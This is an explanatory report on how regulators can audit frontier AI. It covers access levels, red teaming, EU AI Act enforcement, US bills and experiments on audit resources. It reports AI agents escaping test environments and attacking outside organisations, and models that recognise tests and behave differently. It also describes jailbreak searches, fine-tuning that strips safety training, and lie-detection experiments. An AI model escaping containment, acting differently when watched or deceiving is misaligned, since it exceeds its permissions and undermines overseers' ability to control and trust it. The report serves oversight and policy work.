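# How Regulators Can Audit Frontier AI Systems: Access, Red-Team Tests, Interpretability and Staff

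## What an audit of a frontier AI system consists of

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In an audit of a frontier AI system, an outsider checks the system and its developer against a stated claim, rule or standard and reaches a reasoned conclusion. Accountants have long audited company finances, and independent laboratories do something similar for electrical goods and food. AI auditing is still new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and found a growing amount of outside testing but hardly anything that met the paper's definition of an audit.

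### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train a neural network on this data. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and an algorithm slightly adjusts these strengths, called weights, each time the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the network further on selected examples, and rewards it for some kinds of answer and penalises it for others. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout this process, and a company may hold a great many of them.

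The company then builds the finished model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. The fifth stage, deployment, can mean releasing the system to the public or only to the company's own staff, so a model may be in use before any customer knows about it. The last stage, updates, continues for as long as the product is on sale.

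Nobody writes down the model's behaviour during this process. In ordinary software, a programmer writes instructions that a reviewer can read, but a language model's way of answering a question about viruses is spread across weights set by training. Developers alternate training and testing until the results meet their targets. These targets describe the answers developers want in the situations somebody thought to test, but they don't explain how the weights produce an answer. An auditor therefore has no blueprint to check the model against, and can only test its behaviour on a sample of inputs or try to work out what it is doing from its internals, which researchers still understand poorly.

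### Audits, evaluations and red teaming

People in the field use several terms for checking a model, often loosely. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as a scored set of 200 chemistry questions. Verification means confirming that a particular statement is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used in training. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or cause harm. Brundage and colleagues compare it to penetration testing in computer security, where hired attackers look for weaknesses that aren't on any checklist and combine several small ones into a serious breach.

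An audit may draw on all of these, but it adds a standard fixed beforehand and a conclusion for which someone independent is accountable. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) likewise defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based check against predefined standards. A high score on a safety test is not an audit, and neither is a week of red teaming that ends in a list of failures.

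Who does the audit also matters. The developer knows the system best and can look at anything, but it wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outsiders seldom see the results of internal audits, which Verma and colleagues give as one reason the public has little trust in those audits.

A third-party evaluator is further removed from the developer but often sees less, and it may depend on the developer for both its fee and its access. Late in 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive checkpoints, source code and training data and talk to the responsible engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Most evaluators had far less access a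 year earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Some laws now divide the work between companies and government. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's SB 53 has companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the auditing to private firms under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. The argument is reasonable, but several contributors to their paper work for organisations that would do the auditing.

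### One claim, followed through an audit

An audit starts with a claim or a rule. Auditors get access to the system, gather evidence, judge whether the claim is true or the rule has been followed, and write a report that leads to a consequence. For example, a developer might well claim that a new model "does not give dangerous biological help."

The claim that a model does not help people make biological weapons is too vague to test. It must specify whether the user is a trained virologist or a student, whether help means more than a library offers, and whether "the model" includes the product's filters. The last distinction determines what kind of claim the developer is making. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical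 weapons. Such a developer cannot honestly claim that its model lacks the knowledge, only that the safeguards keep it from the wrong people, which requires different tests. A claim can also be true but worthless, such as a company's statement that it thought about safety before deployment. Brundage and colleagues give this example and therefore want auditors to apply outside standards as well, though they concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet.

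Next the auditor needs access to the model, and three terms describe how much. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also includes the ability to train the model further in its definition of white-box access. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word.

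Definitions of the access levels vary. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Black-box access as Charnock and colleagues define it can include seeing this reasoning, while the glossary of Brundage and colleagues lists it under grey-box access. So a reader told only that an evaluator had "black-box access" cannot tell whether the evaluator saw the reasoning.

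For the biological claim, the version of the model matters as much as the depth of access. An auditor who tests only the public product will mostly get refusals, which look the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. To tell which, the auditor needs both the product as customers get it and a "helpful-only" version (one without the trained refusals) with the filters switched off. Auditors can also run short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

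Auditors would gather evidence from several sources. They might ask the helpful-only version expert questions about pathogens to find out what it can answer. Red-teamers would attack the finished product, for example by rephrasing a forbidden request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, both of which still sometimes work. Auditors would also review the company's own test results and incident records, and interview the people who set the filters.

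Much can go wrong at this stage, and the usual result is false reassurance. Testers may not try hard enough to draw out what the model can do. The questions may have leaked into its training data, so that the score reflects memory. A written exam may measure textbook knowledge when the danger lies in practical help in the laboratory. The model may even recognise the test and behave differently. A hurried evaluator can also raise a false alarm by mistaking a fluent answer for a correct one. In biology, Brundage and colleagues point out, the test questions and answer keys may themselves be hazardous, so the auditor cannot simply publish them for others to check.

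The auditor then has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Suppose that the helpful-only version answers expert questions well, that the public product refuses almost every time, and that two red-teamers extracted part of a protocol after three days of trying. The auditor can't settle this from test scores alone and has to estimate how much a partial protocol would help someone who still lacks materials and practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much such material barriers still hold people back.

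Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down an audit's questions, measures and criteria in advance, because an auditor who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can justify almost any verdict. They also want it to count against a company if it refuses access without good reason. In their example of a modest audit, the auditors conclude only that, in three weeks with access through a programming interface, they found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Shortening this to "the model is safe" would claim more than the audit found. Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, and this audit is at the lowest.

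That shortening tends to happen in the report. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state its scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The board, and in some cases the regulator, would receive the full text, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. In the biological case, the public summary will have to omit the most informative details, so outsiders will have to take much of it on trust. The report can also go out of date quickly. If the developer loosens a filter two weeks after the audit, a conclusion about the old filter no longer applies to the current product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

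The last part of an audit is the consequence, if there is one. The developer might strengthen its filters, delay the release or restrict the model to vetted laboratories; a regulator with the legal power might order one of these things or impose a fine. Without that power, an audit that finds dangerous help may lead only to a paragraph in a document published with the model. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has made this objection to the current enthusiasm for outside testers. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Timing also matters, especially for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A finding that arrives after release can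 prevent little misuse, because the developer cannot recall the weights and users can strip out the safeguards.

### One model or the whole company

Everything so far has concerned a single model, but Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should examine the company, because an auditor can be right about what was examined and still misjudge the danger. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it, each of which could invalidate the biological audit.

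The auditor may have examined only the safest of a developer's models. Developers also keep internal research models, special versions for particular customers and early builds for partners, and one of these may answer requests that the flagship refuses. The audited settings may also change later, for example if the developer loosens a filter. A user could spread a dangerous project over many separate conversations, each harmless when read alone, or hand it to software that chains the model's answers together. Finally, a company that guards its public service well may still protect its stored weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

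They therefore ask auditors to examine the models and systems, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and governance, meaning who decides on a release, how the company handles incidents and whether staff feel free to object. Their case rests on reasoning and on parallels with aviation and finance, since nobody had yet carried out an audit on this scale. Events in 2026 give it some support. Over the summer it emerged that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI may yet rebut this allegation in court, but an audit confined to a single model would have had no reason to examine the company's culture.

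A wide scope does not make an auditor independent. Financial auditors have always examined the whole firm, yet they missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues attribute such failures to auditors who depended on a few large clients for their income. A wide scope also requires much more proof. Applied to a whole company, the biological claim would be that no version of any model the company holds gives dangerous help to anyone who can reach it, including the company's own staff and anyone who manages to steal it. To test that, an auditor would first need a complete list of the versions, and in the short audits that are feasible today, the company supplies the list.

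## The legal power to demand an audit

A developer that supplies its own list of models can leave one off, and whether it is penalized depends on the law. Of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, only the EU has given a regulator explicit power to demand a frontier model and test it. As of early December 2026, the regulator did not appear to have used that power. The United States has a mix of state laws, voluntary promises and a bill in Congress, and British government testers examine models at developers' invitation.

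The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models" and puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones, which may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties through its AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, but the Office could not formally investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

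### What the AI Office can demand

The Office can start by requesting documents. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the technical records that the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must include a purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines. The developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but under the European Commission's *Article 91* the developer remains responsible for anything they leave out. This helps with the missing model, because if the Office asks for every version covered by the rules and the company omits one, the omission can itself lead to a fine.

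Records only show what the company has written down, so Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The main trigger for a risk investigation is a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as escalating from information requests to evaluations to orders. However, the text in the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office investigate a systemic risk without first requesting documents. The Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, but does not need the Board's consent.

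Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface other software uses to send a model inputs and receive its answers, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code reveals little about a model's behaviour without the weights, which the article does not mention, so a reluctant company could have argued that the Commission was not entitled to them.

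The European Commission has since written more detailed rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows it to ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure the model runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while testers interact with it. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees have. If employees can use a version without the trained refusals, the Commission can presumably ask for that too.

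The regulation also lets the Commission act against less obvious forms of obstruction. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, because a company might grant access but make the connection so slow that testers finish only a fraction of their work. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, because a developer that could read the test questions might work out what the Commission suspected, or train its next model on them. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer asked for its weights could reply that an API would be enough.

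The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and look at their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would be difficult to apply, since much of the practical experience of testing frontier models comes from working with the companies that make them. The Commission would have to weigh OpenAI's recent agreements with four evaluators, for example, if it wanted to appoint any of them in 2027. It can appoint members of the scientific panel without a public call for candidates, but it must check their independence in the same way. The developer may object in writing to the choice of expert.

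Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Office enter a developer's premises. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, however, the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system built by the same company as the underlying model. ChatGPT seems to fit that description, so inspectors might be able to visit OpenAI to investigate ChatGPT, even though they could not do so to investigate the underlying model.

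### Fines, restrictions and recall

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets this same maximum for refusing access, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer and breaking the Act's other rules for these models. Christoph mistakenly gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing access or information. Those figures come from another part of the Act and, according to Mondaq, apply to providers of AI systems that give wrong information to the authorities. Christoph may have confused the two provisions.

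If the maximum fine for refusing an evaluation were a third of the maximum for failing one, a developer with a dangerous model would have good reason to refuse. Equal maximums remove most of that incentive, but perhaps not all of it, because refusing also denies the Commission the evidence it would need to order changes to the model.

The maximum fine depends on the company's revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion by Christoph's estimate, while a young company with little revenue would face a maximum of €15 million. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

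Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to the same 3%. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"; worrying documents alone are not enough. A developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

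These procedures can be slow. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and formal steps such as an information request restart that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. A developer may have replaced the model several times by then. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely at first sight.

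### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal information requests to developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler writes as a representative of model providers who saw the Office's work first-hand.

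In its requests about safety and security, the Office asked how developers protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them and how the companies monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published the required summaries of their training data. When Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the requests, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not say which companies had received them. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that by October the Commission had named two, OpenAI and Anthropic.

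Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead a recipient because, as Mondaq explains, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about AI systems. But a company that receives a request about models under Article 91 has to reply.

Over the summer, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, states that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen gave more detail in Lisbon in November. The Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests when it sent the companies further questions on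 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached the companies about the incidents in October, so there may have been more than one round of questions.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, Article 91 has a limit that fines cannot remove, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The Office would have to investigate for itself, using the access that Article 92 provides.

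The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* and some other outlets described its information requests as the opening of an investigation. But in early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Such proceedings could lead to a fine but would not necessarily involve anyone testing a model.

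The slow start fits the Office's stated approach. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to begin with informal exchanges with a developer, called "technical compliance dialogues", and to use formal powers if these fail. Christoph compares the Office's position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year.

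### Models still in testing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were undergoing tests when they attacked other organisations, so it is unclear whether the AI Act applied to them. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach here. According to Punto Informatico, they argue that the Act covers models already on the market, which a model in testing is not.

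A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act does apply if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different basis for a case. They acknowledge that the Act exempts research, but say the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

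The lawyers have a point about the official's argument, since an attack on a company may well affect the market without the model being offered for sale there. But under their reading, an agent that escaped onto the internet before its developer released it would fall outside the rules, even though loss of control is one of the risks the Act is supposed to address. OpenAI and Anthropic may also find it harder to argue that the subject is outside the Commission's authority, because both have signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act, which commits them to reduce risks and report serious incidents. A court may eventually have to decide.

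The official's concession about the testing phase may matter more for auditing than the dispute over escapes. On this reading, the Commission's power begins when a model is released or escapes, while an auditor would want to examine it earlier. The interim measures in the implementing regulation might apply before release, since they include preventing a model from "being made available on the market". But the phrase could equally mean stopping further sales of a model that is already available. Unless the Commission takes a broader view, a developer that gives the AI Office access before release will probably do so voluntarily.

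### State laws and a federal bill in the United States

No federal law in the United States yet requires developers to have their frontier models audited. California has begun to regulate auditors but has not settled whether developers must admit them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the most advanced developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

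Illinois goes further with SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, relies mainly on developers' published safety plans and their reports of incidents.

After the summer's attacks, the heads of leading AI companies also committed to independent evaluation, and several companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the federal government. The Accord does not give any official the power to enter a company or fine it for breaking its commitments. CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce, also lacks these powers and depends on agreements with developers for access.

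A bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would make audits compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and set up two kinds of review, depending on the developer's size.

A developer would need an annual compliance audit if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would choose and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, though the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying or even note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and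 a redacted copy.

The audit would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, a published document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but the developer would still choose the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. A company that set lax thresholds could therefore pass. The bill is unclear about whether the government would see the full audit report. One provision requires the developer to send officials the redacted report, while another requires it to give them an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

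The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. This organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed them. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer would have less chance to negotiate findings before officials saw them.

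The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through one of several kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This standard is hard to audit because the verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, and there is no agreed way to estimate either.

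A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This should discourage lenient reports, although it might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations.

The bill also avoids much of the European dispute over models in testing. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, and licensed verifiers would have to examine how a company uses its models internally as well as the models it releases. The bill would cover an agent that escaped during internal work much more clearly than the European rules do.

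Its fines are lower than the EU's for the largest companies. A developer that broke the rules on frameworks, compliance audits and reporting could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. A violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million, while Alphabet could owe more than €9 billion under the AI Act. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

None of this will happen soon. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if they did, developers would have a year to arrange the first compliance audit. They would have at least a year to hire a verifier after the government had licensed one with room for new clients.

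### What UK AISI can and cannot require

UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory powers of its own, so it cannot legally require a developer to do anything. It can ask for access, test what a developer provides, publish results and advise ministers, but it cannot demand weights or documents or delay a release. It also has to work within whatever time the developer allows.

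Even so, pre-release tests by UK AISI and CAISI have already led to fixes, while the AI Office, which has far stronger powers, has apparently not yet carried out an Article 92 evaluation. Developers have reasons to cooperate with a capable tester that cannot punish them, because they get free expert work and can correct mistakes in private. Voluntary testing is weakest when a developer expects bad results, because it can then limit or refuse access.

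Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but such a statement does not compel a developer to accept an evaluation. The table compares the main arrangements as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who audits | Compulsory access | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | AI Office, or experts appointed by the Commission | Information and documents; the model by API, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of employees | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
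| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Independent auditor hired by the developer | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Published summary; court order; up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | Licensed organisation hired by the developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | Report to the government with recommended corrections |
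| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | Private evaluators | Contract with the developer; compulsory embedding under study | Depends on the contract and other state law |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Outside auditors | None | No legal penalty under the Accord |
| CAISI and UK AISI (voluntary testing) | Government testers | None | Advice, which the developer may decline |

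## The access, data and computing power an auditor needs

Under the EU rules, the access the Commission demands must suit the purpose of its evaluation. UK AISI has no power to demand access, so it must persuade developers that it needs the access it requests. Both therefore need to know which question each kind of access would answer. The table draws on lists by Charnock and colleagues and by Brundage and colleagues.

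| What the auditor gets | Audit question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs, with any written reasoning | Does the system give harmful answers to the requests tested? |
| Probabilities of each possible next word | How likely was a harmful answer that did not appear? |
| Activations | Is there something inside the model that its answers conceal? |
| Weights, with the ability to train the model further | What could the model do if someone stole or modified it? |
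| A version without safeguards | Does the model lack dangerous knowledge, or only refuse to share it? |
| Training data | What could the model have learned, and had it already seen the test questions? |
| Logs | Did the company train and test the model as it claims? |
| Documents | What rules did the company set, and which tools and filters does the product use? |
| Interviews with staff | Do people follow the written rules? |
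| Many queries | How often does a failure occur? |
| Computing power | Would a longer or more thorough search have found more? |
| Time | Can the auditor design tests for this model, or only run existing ones? |

Access to a model's probabilities helps an auditor assess rare answers. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who sees only its answers would probably need thousands of queries to come across it. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate how likely that answer is.

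Companies sometimes give an evaluator assurances instead of documents. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own test results. Such an assurance is easy to give, but it doesn't show the evaluator how well the company did its tests.

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

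### The argument against black-box audits

Much of the current debate about access began with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors could do little more than query the leading closed models. Google had told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

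Casper and colleagues disagree, mainly because testing a sample of prompts can't prove that a model is safe. A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, and an auditor can try only some of them. One harmful answer proves that the model can fail, but after any number of harmless answers, the next prompt might still produce a harmful one. The choice of prompts also affects the result, and a developer that knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault. When a product refuses a request, a black-box auditor often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it.

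An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to search for a prompt that makes the model fail. The search can produce prompts that look like gibberish and that no human tester would think of typing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor who can train the model further can also check for dangerous knowledge that the model normally refuses to share, since training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training.

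White-box access also lets an auditor look for information inside the model. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can only suggest that it doesn't. Casper and colleagues argue that the auditor would have stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, because the model can hardly adapt to something it does not represent. The test is much less useful if a classifier succeeds, because a capable model probably represents its users' politics even if it doesn't pander to them.

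Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and emphasize its advantages. Black-box tests work on any model and carry less risk of a leak. They also write that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the developer gives the auditor the same system it gives customers and the system behaves the same way when tested. They leave open when an auditor needs more access.

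### Measuring how much each resource helps

Cen returned to this question two years later in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which cites earlier comparisons of access levels with mixed results. In a 2025 experiment, a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team limited to queries missed, but in another study white-box lie detectors did only slightly better than black-box ones. Goyal and colleagues suspected that the argument about access had distracted people from data and computing power, and they measured all three together.

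Goyal and colleagues simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that was given what an auditor would see and had to reach the auditor's conclusion. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or the probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the activations of one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. They measured data by the number of queries, or of recorded conversations for language models, and computing power by the probe's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. They ran every combination of access, data and computing power 64 times, with different random starting points and samples.

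They plotted the results like a contour map, with each line joining combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. If the same line passes through "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", an auditor can trade access for queries. If adding more of a resource never improves the audit, the auditor has no reason to ask for more of it.

#### Fairness

In the fairness experiment, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. Each turned five numbers, one of which marked group membership, into a yes or a no. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between the average predictions for the two groups:

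gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a model approved 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap would be 0.15. Each estimate used 4 to 100 queries, and the probes had 500 to 200,000 parameters. The final test used 253 classifiers held out from the probes' training.

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap in approval rates between the two groups is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. The outputs therefore contain the information the auditor needs, and the main limit is how many of them the auditor has. With four queries, two for each group, an auditor can observe approval rates of only 0, 50 or 100%.

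Computing power may have mattered more because of the method than because fairness audits need it. The probes had to learn the task from examples, whereas an auditor could subtract one average from the other, which takes almost no computing power. With 100 queries, each probe received 5,450 numbers as input, and the smallest probes had only one unit in each layer to process them.

#### Manipulation

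For the manipulation experiment, Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer that runs the model on a different input and presents the result as the answer to the auditor's query. A lender, for example, might report its decision on a similar applicant who got the opposite answer. The researchers chose false inputs close to the real ones to make the swap hard to notice. They used 1,500 small classifiers, with 1 to 1,400 queries each.

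They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

With only the yes-or-no answer, the score stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. An auditor who doesn't already know how the model decides cannot tell that a "yes" belongs to somebody else. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, and seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still held details of the input that later layers had lost. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little, and larger probes rarely helped.

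Access mattered most here, but even with these gains the average score was only about 0.69, far too low to accuse a developer of cheating based on one response. The simulated developer was also easier to catch than a real one might be, because it handed over genuine activations from the wrong input. A more determined developer could forge activations to fit the query. Goyal and colleagues expect forging activations to be harder than changing an answer, since many layers would have to be consistent with one another, but they did not test this.

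#### Lies

The lie-detection experiment used four open-weight language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a collection of model replies labelled as honest or as lies. In the training conversations, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and got the same statement right when it wasn't. There were about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,400 conversations for each model, and the probes were trained on 100 to 3,000 of those conversations.

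The layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. This is probably because each layer in a language model adds to what the earlier ones have computed, so the last layer still contains much of that information. In the small classifiers, by contrast, each hidden layer was half the width of the one before, so information about the input was more likely to be lost.

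More data could make up for most of the missing access. Without activations, increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 raised a probe's score by about 0.17, to 0.90. A probe with activations from one layer scored 0.92 with 100 conversations, so adding that layer raised the score slightly more than using thirty times as much data did. With 3,000 conversations, the probe with activations scored 0.98, a gain of about 0.06. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 conversations.

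The value of access also depended on the model. Probes that used just the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. A regulator that based its access rules on Gemma might conclude that auditors hardly need activations, and then find that auditors do need them for another model.

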